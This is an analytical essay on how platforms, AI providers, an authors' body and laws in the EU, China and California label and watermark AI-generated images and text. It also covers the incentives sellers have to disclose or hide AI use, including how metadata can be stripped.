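On 1 July 2024 Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info", which people could click for an explanation. PetaPixel objected in *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) that the label would still seem to "punish" photographers who use Photoshop more heavily than people who generate entire images.

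Few people who saw Meta's AI label clicked on it. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports over a trillion displays of the label on Instagram between 1 and 29 October 2024, and over 60 million clicks or other actions on it, or about six per 100,000 displays. Facebook had 26 million actions on 380 billion displays, or about seven per 100,000. So nearly all viewers saw only the words "AI info", which could mean that AI was used to remove a speck or to invent a scene. Meta counted only the content it had labelled, so these figures don't show how much AI content it missed.

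By April 2026, Meta was putting the label directly on a picture post only if its file contained a signal that AI had created the picture. For pictures that AI had modified, Meta had moved the information into a menu.

The original label gave photographers a reason to remove the metadata from their files. A photographer who had used AI only to erase a speck could avoid the words "Made with AI" by exporting a copy without metadata, or by switching to an editor that doesn't record the use of AI. Many photographers may not have done so, and those who removed the metadata could also have lost their name and copyright notice, which it often holds. Someone passing off AI pictures as photographs has less to lose by deleting it. Each honest photographer who removed the record would also have made a missing record look more normal, which helps people who want to hide their use of AI.

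### Instagram's rule for realistic AI images

On 2 December 2026 Meta began requiring labels on realistic AI images, as it already did for realistic video and audio. According to KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules*, a picture needs a label if people "could reasonably mistake AI-generated content for a real photo", so the lamp seller's picture clearly needs one. Cartoons don't need labels, and neither do pictures with minor edits such as beauty filters, background blur or colour correction.

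If Meta detects an unlabelled picture of this kind, it stops recommending the post, though existing followers can still see it. Accounts that break the rule repeatedly can lose recommendations for everything they post. Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that creators can regain recommendations by adding the label or asking for a review.

A labelled post could reach fewer people on Instagram, even though Instagram promises not to penalise posts for having a label. Viewers can still react to the label, and TikTok posts with an AI disclosure got about 7% less engagement in the study by Carney and colleagues. If Instagram recommends posts partly because people engage with them, KBY Technologies may be too optimistic in concluding that a labelled picture keeps the reach it would have had.

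The new rule makes hiding riskier. Until now, if Meta detected a seller's AI picture, it only added the label that an honest seller would have added anyway. Suppose a label reduces the lamp seller's engagement by 7%, and 60% of the seller's total engagement comes through recommendations (an invented share). Silence now gives the seller more engagement than disclosure only if the chance of detection is below 7 ÷ 60, or about 12%, by the break-even formula for disclosure and exposure. The true threshold is higher, because a seller who gets caught can add the label and become eligible for recommendations again.

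A seller may be able to keep the chance of detection low by uploading a screenshot of an AI-made image. KBY Technologies reports that Meta's detection depends on metadata, including C2PA records, and that Meta admits it can't label every AI-made image. A screenshot lacks the C2PA record contained in the original ChatGPT file, although OpenAI's public checker might still find the watermark. Unless Meta also looks for watermarks, its penalty for missing labels also gives sellers more reason to remove the records.

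Mistakes also have more serious consequences now. In September 2026, *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (gen-ai.news, 2026) described complaints that the label appeared on photographs after people removed the background in Canva, a design app, while some AI images went unlabelled. Under the new rule, a photographer whose work is labelled this way could lose recommendations until a review succeeds. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Instagram's admission that its systems "may not always get this right".

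Instagram now warns people before they publish a picture with signals of AI use. The warning shows them those signals and, where possible, the tool that added them. It would have spared photographers much confusion in 2024, but it also shows anyone who wants to hide AI use which signals to remove, and lets them check whether the removal worked.

Paid advertisements have separate rules. Meta labels ad images if an advertiser created or significantly edited them with Meta's own AI features, or if it detects that another company's AI tool was used. To detect other companies' tools, it relies on metadata such as C2PA records, according to Social Media Today. An advertiser might therefore avoid the label on a ChatGPT image by uploading a screenshot without the original metadata, but this wouldn't work for an image generated in Meta's ad software, because Meta already knows how it was made.

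### Image generators that mark their output

Meta can read a record only if the image generator wrote one. OpenAI has extended its marking in stages:

| Date | What OpenAI introduced |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Content Credentials on images from DALL·E 3, and later on output from its ImageGen and Sora tools |
| 19 May 2026 | SynthID watermarks on images from ChatGPT, Codex and its developer interface; a preview of a public checker |
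| 31 July 2026 | SynthID watermarks on audio; a way for other companies' software to use the checker |
| 5 October 2026 | A text watermark in the EU |

In May 2026 OpenAI also announced that it had become a "C2PA Conforming Generator Product", which gives platforms a trusted way to read its records and pass them on. But OpenAI doesn't promise full coverage for models it will soon retire, including two older image models that developers can use. It has discontinued Sora, its video tool.

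Tools for checking where an image came from are still split among companies. OpenAI's tool looks only for OpenAI's signals. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, mentions a research demo from Meta that helps people check whether an image came from Meta AI. A shopper with a suspicious picture might have to try several checkers, and even if none of them found anything, the picture could still have come from a generator that doesn't mark its output. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that the companies behind many of the other tools have little incentive to adopt provenance standards.

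AI companies' incentive to mark the images their generators make depends partly on what platforms do with the marks. When Meta turns a mark into a visible label, a seller who fears the label has a reason to choose a generator that doesn't mark its images. More visible labelling could therefore draw some customers to unmarked tools, unless the law requires every generator to mark its images.

### Proof that a person made it

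Dislike of AI can also make proof of human work valuable, but the evidence on how valuable is mixed. Crediting a human editor was associated with higher sales on the car site. However, denying AI use barely helped the CDC's messages, and Abel and Johnson's readers offered no more money for a story they believed a person had written.

Photographers can supply such proof most easily, because a camera can create the record. Instagram has added a "camera capture" label, which for now covers only photos and videos taken with its in-app camera. The lamp maker could use it to show that the lamp exists, but it wouldn't cover pictures taken with a professional's camera. Instagram says that a post without the label isn't necessarily AI-made, and that the label doesn't affect reach.

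Some cameras can sign a photo when it is taken, but a novelist can only claim that a person wrote the book, and any seller of AI novels can make the same claim. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to explain what happens when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, or "lemons". The same reasoning applies to books. To use invented figures, suppose readers would pay $8 for a novel they knew a person had written and $4 for one they knew AI had written, and a human novelist needs $6.50 a copy to keep writing.

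1. A hundred novels say "written by a human" on the cover, and ten of them are lying. Readers who know this, but not which ten, will pay 0.9 × $8 + 0.1 × $4, or $7.60.
2. The claim lets an AI novel sell for $7.60 instead of $4, so more sellers of AI novels start to make it.
3. When more than 37.5% of the claims are false, the price drops below $6.50 and human novelists begin to give up.
4. Their departure leaves a larger share of false claims, so the price falls further towards $4.

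Readers lose too, because they can no longer buy the human-written novels they were willing to pay $8 for. Real markets hold up better than this when readers know an author's earlier books or can find a reviewer they trust. New authors suffer most, because readers who don't know their work have only the author's claim that a human wrote the book.

The problem also depends on how much more readers would pay for human writing. If they would pay only a few cents more, few sellers would bother to lie about using AI.

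### The Authors Guild's Human Authored mark

A certificate can keep the claim that a work is human-made valuable if it makes lying unprofitable. The Authors Guild, an organisation for American writers, tried out its Human Authored mark with members in January 2025. The Guild later opened it to all authors of books published in the United States and announced plans to sell certifications to publishers in bulk. Unpublished authors can certify their manuscripts too.

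According to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, members register for free, while others pay $10 per title and prove their identity through an outside verification company. Every author signs an agreement that AI generated no more than a trivial amount of the text. Each title gets a registration number, and readers can look it up in a public database.

The Guild draws the line in a different place from Amazon.

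| Use of AI | Must the author declare it to Amazon? | Can the book carry the Guild's mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar | No | Yes |
| Rewriting many of the author's sentences | No | No |
| Developing the characters and plot | No | Against the spirit of the scheme |
| Making the cover | Yes | Against the spirit of the scheme |

A novelist who wrote every chapter and then had AI polish the sentences doesn't have to tell Amazon, but the book doesn't qualify for the Human Authored label. If a book has no label, readers can't tell whether AI wrote all of it, AI only polished the prose, or the author never applied for the label.

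The Guild doesn't check the books, and says it knows of no truly reliable way to test for AI text. This is a little too pessimistic about the best current detectors, although a good humanizer can defeat them. The Guild could use a detector to choose which authors to ask for drafts and notes, without treating its result as proof of cheating.

The Guild's scheme relies instead on the threat of legal action. An author who puts the mark on an AI-written book breaks the licence, infringes the Guild's trademark and may be defrauding customers. The Guild says such authors could owe significant damages, and it plans to get retailers to remove their books. It compares the scheme to an ordinary book contract, in which authors promise that the work is original and publishers don't verify this before signing. But a publisher has dealt with the author and has its own money at stake, so it has more reason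 to look closely. The Guild depends on its own monitoring and on reports from readers, who mostly can't recognise AI text.

The scheme seems better at stopping mass production than at catching a single dishonest author. Registering 370 novels, the number Coral Hart has written with AI, would cost a non-member only $3,700, which is little compared with a six-figure income. But the identity check and the Guild's yearly limit on new titles per author are much harder to get around, even with 21 pen names.

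The Guild would prefer labels on AI-generated books and has campaigned since 2023 for laws requiring them. It offers the mark in the meantime because its members wanted a way to distinguish their work.

The Guild says the risks of misusing the mark will "most certainly" outweigh any benefit, but that depends on how often the Guild catches false claims. Novels with substantial AI text released in early 2026 earned about $11,500 each in their launch period. If the mark raised that by 6%, about the size of the AI penalty in story ratings, a false claim would bring in roughly $690, or $680 after the fee. With a 1% chance of being caught, cheating would lose money on average only if the punishment cost the author more than $68,000. If the mark became popular enough to raise sales by 30%, the punishment would have to be about five times as large, or the Guild would have to catch about five times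 as many cheats.

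## The European Union's marking and labelling rules

The Authors Guild would prefer a law that requires labels on AI-generated books. The European Union's labelling law, Article 50 of its AI Act, requires visible labels on only a few kinds of content and relies on hidden marks for most of the rest. A publisher in Paris can still sell a novel written entirely by AI without telling readers.

### Duties of providers and deployers

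Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the article in full. The article distinguishes providers, the companies that supply an AI system, from deployers, who use one in their work. OpenAI is a provider, and the lamp seller is a deployer.

| Who has the duty | What it covers | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | AI-made text, images, audio and video | Mark the output so that software can detect it |
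| Provider | Chatbots and other systems that deal with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| Deployer | Deepfakes | Tell the audience that AI made or altered the content |
| Deployer | Text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Tell readers that AI wrote or altered it |

Providers' marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only as far as is technically feasible, given the cost and the state of the art. A watermark that heavy rewriting removes can therefore still comply if no better one exists.

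Providers don't have to mark standard edits, or changes that don't substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. According to AI News, a routine photo touch-up doesn't need to be marked, but an AI-generated picture that replaces the photo does. The European Commission also excludes source code and short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters.

The Act's definition of a deepfake is broader than the everyday one. It covers AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would wrongly be taken for authentic. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic or satirical work, the deployer must still disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as in a film's credits.

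AI-generated text on a matter of public interest needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes this as an exception for text "meaningfully edited by a human", which sounds stricter than the rule itself. If an editor reads an AI-written report carefully, finds nothing wrong and publishes it unchanged, the report seems to qualify for the exception.

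Some publishers disclose more than Article 50 requires. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, tells readers that AI drafted the article and human editors revised it. Article 50 would not require this notice because the editors reviewed the text.

### Marketing that needs no visible label

Much everyday marketing falls outside the labelling duty. The table applies the article to things a lamp shop might publish. The two rows on altered photographs follow Addleshaw Goddard's advice, and the others are based on a reading of the legal text that a court might not share.

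| Content | Visible label? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written product description | No | It isn't about a matter of public interest |
| AI-made cartoon of a lamp | No | Nobody would take it for a photograph |
| Real photograph with routine AI touch-ups | No | The changes are minor |
| Real photograph in which AI makes the lamp look better than it is | Probably | It misrepresents a real object |
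| Realistic AI picture of a lamp the shop sells | Probably | Shoppers would take it for a photograph |
| AI video of a real actor praising the lamp | Yes | It imitates a real person |
| AI article on lamps and fire safety, posted unread | Probably | Fire safety is a matter of public interest |
| The same article, after a responsible editor has reviewed it | No | The editorial exception applies |

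The duty to label a picture depends on whether it would fool people, so a seller may have to choose between a realistic AI picture with a label and an obvious illustration without one. On Taboola, AI pictures that did not look AI-made had a click-through rate of 0.79%, compared with 0.62% for those that did. If a label reduced clicks by 7%, about the loss of engagement on TikTok, the realistic picture would still get 0.73%. If it reduced them by 31%, as in the beauty test, the rate would fall to 0.55%, and the seller would do better with the illustration. These figures come from different products and audiences, so they show only how the choice depends on how much a label reduces clicks.

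The rule on public-interest text gives publishers a reason to have someone check AI articles before they appear. Readers may get fewer errors that way, but they still won't learn that AI wrote the article.

A shop that uses AI to answer customers has less freedom to hide it. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission's guidelines require AI agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act.

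### Dates and fines

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 June | The Commission published the final Code of Practice |
| 2 August | Article 50 began to apply, and new AI systems had to mark their output from launch |
| 2 December | The marking duty reached systems that were already on the EU market before 2 August |

In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) traces the four extra months to the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act. The delay applied only to providers' marks. From 2 August, a seller who published a deepfake had to label it.

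A provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The 3% figure is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million. Deployers who break the labelling rules face the same maximum. For small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum is instead the lower of the two figures.

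A lamp shop with a turnover of €100,000 could therefore be fined at most €3,000. If a label would reduce its profit by €200 a year, then, counting only the fine, the shop would be better off leaving the label out as long as the yearly chance of the maximum fine stayed below about 7%. An authority with thousands of shops to watch may struggle to make a fine even that likely, because it would have to notice the unlabelled picture and then show that AI made it.

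### The Code of Practice

Article 50 sets a goal for marking but doesn't name a method. The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, sets out practical steps. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law, but Jones Day expects in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) that the Code will become an important reference point for proving compliance. Signing also has a practical advantage, because the Commission promises in *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code.

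Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes how the company is carrying out its commitments under the Code. Claude's text carries a watermark, and supported files such as PNG and JPEG images carry a provenance record in the Content Credentials format. OpenAI and Google add a watermark to images as a backup for the record. Plain text has to rely on a watermark alone, because copying and pasting a paragraph leaves behind any record attached to the original file.

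The Code sets a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, for watermarking text, and many product descriptions and customer reviews are shorter than that. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers.

A single text of that length gives a detector little evidence, but several checked together can give much more. In the earlier green-list example, where 65% of the tokens were green, a 100-token description would have a *z* of 3. Twenty such descriptions from one shop, checked together, would have a *z* of about 13. Watermarking texts below the threshold could therefore reveal that AI had written much of a shop's catalogue, even if no single description gave a reliable answer. Anthropic applies the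 watermark to all text from its supported models, including text below the threshold.

Anthropic offers anyone a free tool that checks files for Claude's records. For now, the company gives its text detector only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to some businesses that must check their own Claude output. OpenAI also restricts its text detector, though Abu-Fadel notes that a newsroom could qualify.

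These detectors also fall short of Article 50's call for "interoperable" marks, because each looks only for its own company's watermark. Interoperability is easier for images, because many companies share the Content Credentials format. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners in Google's provenance work.

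Article 50 doesn't ban removing a mark or require social networks or shops to preserve one. A voluntary code can't fill that gap because it binds only the companies that sign it. A seller who strips a picture's provenance record by taking a screenshot doesn't break Article 50, but publishing the picture without a required label would break it.

### Who signed and what they did

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November, the European Commission listed 266. Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and the image-model company Black Forest Labs. The deployers include Lufthansa, Bulgari, several advertising agencies and many small firms.

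Midjourney, Stability AI, Adobe, xAI, Amazon, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list, but they may still mark their output. Adobe's Photoshop, for example, was already writing signals of AI use into files in 2024, when Meta's label confused many photographers.

| Chatbot | Text watermark in the EU | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Yes, on all 19 models that Anthropic lists | The same |
| ChatGPT | Yes, for eligible text, in a rollout that began in October | Not by default |
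| Gemini | Yes, reportedly since 2024 | The same, as far as is known |

Claude has the clearest record. By 3 December, Anthropic listed text watermarks for both new and older models, though six of the older ones may not carry the watermark reliably if a developer changes settings such as the temperature. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of words, and so how much room there is to embed a watermark.

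Rijo points out that OpenAI's documents don't explain what makes text "eligible" for the watermark. It is unclear how much of ChatGPT's European text is ineligible, or whether the rollout was complete by 2 December.

Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* reports that Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and Rijo's *Explaining SynthID* (2026) lists text among the media that SynthID covers. Neither report establishes whether the watermark covers every Gemini product, including text that other companies generate through Google's developer tools.

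Businesses that build on these models also have duties, because a company that turns an OpenAI model into its own writing assistant can become the provider of that assistant. OpenAI leaves the watermark off for such customers unless they turn it on, so a European start-up that never looks at the setting could break the law without trying to hide anything. Anthropic avoids this problem for Claude's text by applying the watermark in the model, whichever product the text comes from. It still tells business customers to work out their own obligations.

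### Whether a common duty ends the competition

OpenAI's 2023 survey suggested that a chatbot company could lose users if it watermarked its output and its competitors did not. After Anthropic announced its watermark in August, TechRadar's *‘New models will mark AI-generated content from day one’* quoted a prediction that Claude was "about to start hemorrhaging customers". If every provider has to mark its output, users who dislike watermarks have fewer alternatives.

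The duty works only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. In the earlier example with two providers, a company that watermarked alone lost 10% of its use, and one that broke a shared promise gained 7 units. Suppose a provider earns a fifth of its worldwide revenue in the EU, that revenue follows use, and the authorities can impose the 3% maximum once a year:

1. If its rival doesn't watermark, obeying the law costs the provider 10% of its EU revenue, or 2% of worldwide revenue.
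2. A fine of 3% makes up for this only if the chance of receiving it is above 2 ÷ 3, or about 67%.
3. If the rival does watermark, obeying costs 7% of EU revenue, or 1.4% of worldwide revenue.
4. The chance of a fine then has to be above 1.4 ÷ 3, or about 47%.

Each company that complies makes it cheaper for the next to do so. Even a 47% chance of the maximum fine in a single year would be high, so on these invented figures, fines alone might not be enough to make companies comply. But a large provider also risks its reputation and its relations with the regulator, and the assumed 10% loss may be far too high.

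The duty appears to have changed the main providers' behaviour. Anthropic gives the AI Act as its reason for watermarking, and OpenAI marks output by default only in the EU. But OpenAI's EU-only default also limits the duty's effect, because a client in Berlin can receive an unmarked report if the consultant used ChatGPT in New York.

The law is also easiest to enforce against large providers. A regulator with access to the detectors could ask each chatbot for a few hundred long answers and check how many carry a mark. It would have only a handful of popular chatbots to test, whereas millions of sellers might leave a label off a picture.

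### Models and tools outside the system

Requiring all big chatbots to mark their output still leaves some unmarked alternatives, because some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Commission notes that the legal duty to mark applies to providers of AI systems, although model developers can sign the Code to help those providers. A company that builds a public chatbot from a downloaded model has to mark its output, even if the model is free.

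A private user of such a model can often avoid the mark. The software that picks each word from the model's probabilities usually adds the text watermark. Someone who runs the model on their own computer controls that software and can use a version without a watermark. They could also have the model rewrite text from ChatGPT, which would remove OpenAI's watermark.

The Act covers any company that offers an AI system on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere, such as DeepSeek and Midjourney. But a small foreign company with no office or assets in the EU may have little reason to fear a fine, and users can reach its website as easily as any other.

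A humanizer service that uses AI to rewrite essays is itself a provider of AI-made text, so it would seem to have to mark its output, which would defeat the purpose of many such tools. The company might argue that it only edits and leaves the meaning unchanged. That defence looks weak when the service replaces most of the words, but it has some support in the exception for systems that don't substantially alter the user's material "or the semantics thereof". Scribbr, QuillBot, StealthGPT and Undetectable AI do not appear under those names on the Commission's list of signatories.

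As a rough example with invented shares, suppose European shoppers see 100 AI-written articles of about 300 words, 60 from chatbots that watermark and 40 from tools that don't. Half of the 60 are unedited, and people have changed a tenth of the words in the other half. At detection rates like those OpenAI published for such passages, 92% for unedited text and 66% for edited text, someone with access to every detector would find about 47 of the 100. Paraphrasing would quickly lower that number. Even if all the large chatbots complied fully, a missing watermark would be little evidence of who wrote a text.

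### Hidden marks and the disclosure penalty

Article 50 requires providers to put a hidden mark on AI-made content, but the mark leads to the disclosure penalty only if somebody checks for it and tells the audience. Ball calls this "Machine-Only Transparency". She points out that a person who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

Article 50 also requires that people receive the information described in its first four paragraphs clearly, and no later than their first exposure to the content. Ball argues that detectors most people can't access meet this requirement only formally. The paragraph on marking requires a machine-readable signal and doesn't mention telling the audience anything, which weakens her argument legally. But she is right that, in practice, the marking doesn't inform most shoppers.

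Google now treats the two kinds of mark differently. On 14 August, less than two weeks after the duties began, it started letting Gemini users remove the visible watermark from AI content, but it kept the invisible SynthID signal (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). The change covers images, videos and music, and the files also keep their provenance data, according to Gizchina's *Google Finally Lets You Remove Gemini's Visible AI Watermark* (2026). A lamp seller who uses Gemini can now download a picture without the mark shoppers would have noticed, and has to add a label if the picture needs one.

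The hidden mark can also fail to show what readers care about, which is whether AI wrote a text or only edited it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, notes that Claude may mark text it has only proofread, which the Act exempts, while a publisher can leave a fully AI-written article unlabelled. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press releases drafted by people could also be marked if Claude tidied or translated them. The risk is real for translation but small for light proofreading.

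Hidden marks also matter to a seller deciding whether to disclose AI use. Staying silent avoids the certain penalty for disclosure but risks exposure, which is usually more harmful. That risk is tiny for a lamp description but could be substantial for a novel. In the green-list example, a novel of 120,000 tokens would still have a *z* of about 7 if editing had left only 51% of its tokens green, compared with the 50% expected without a watermark. A real detector would have to discount repeated phrases, which can distort the count. Still, a newspaper with access to Anthropic's detector could investigate a case like *Shy Girl* with much better evidence than style, provided the text came from a watermarked Claude model.

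Platforms could make hidden marks visible on a much larger scale, as Instagram already does for some images. In Politico's report, which Uuk summarises, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge says that AI providers will have to work with platforms to display the marks. He also points to evidence that engagement falls significantly once people know that AI made something. Platforms that earn money from engagement therefore have a reason to leave the marks hidden, and Article 50 doesn't require them to display them.

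### China and California

China relies much more on visible labels than the EU does. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text as well as pictures, audio and video. Many AI services must add a visible or audible notice, and all must put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Social platforms must check for that label and warn viewers, even when they only suspect that a post is AI-made. A user can ask for a copy without the visible notice but then becomes responsible for labelling it, and the service must keep a record of the request for at least six months. The measures also ban maliciously removing or forging labels and supplying tools to do so. A Chinese lamp seller therefore has fewer lawful ways to hide an AI picture than a French one, although taking a private screenshot is equally easy in both countries.

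California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers images, video and audio but not text. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's duties. Providers with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in what their systems make, let users add a visible one, and give the public a free tool for detecting their content. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Because users decide whether to add the visible label, the law does little to make sellers disclose. The amendment goes further than Article 50 on what happens after content is uploaded. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find and may not knowingly remove it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer buyers a way to record that a picture came from a camera.
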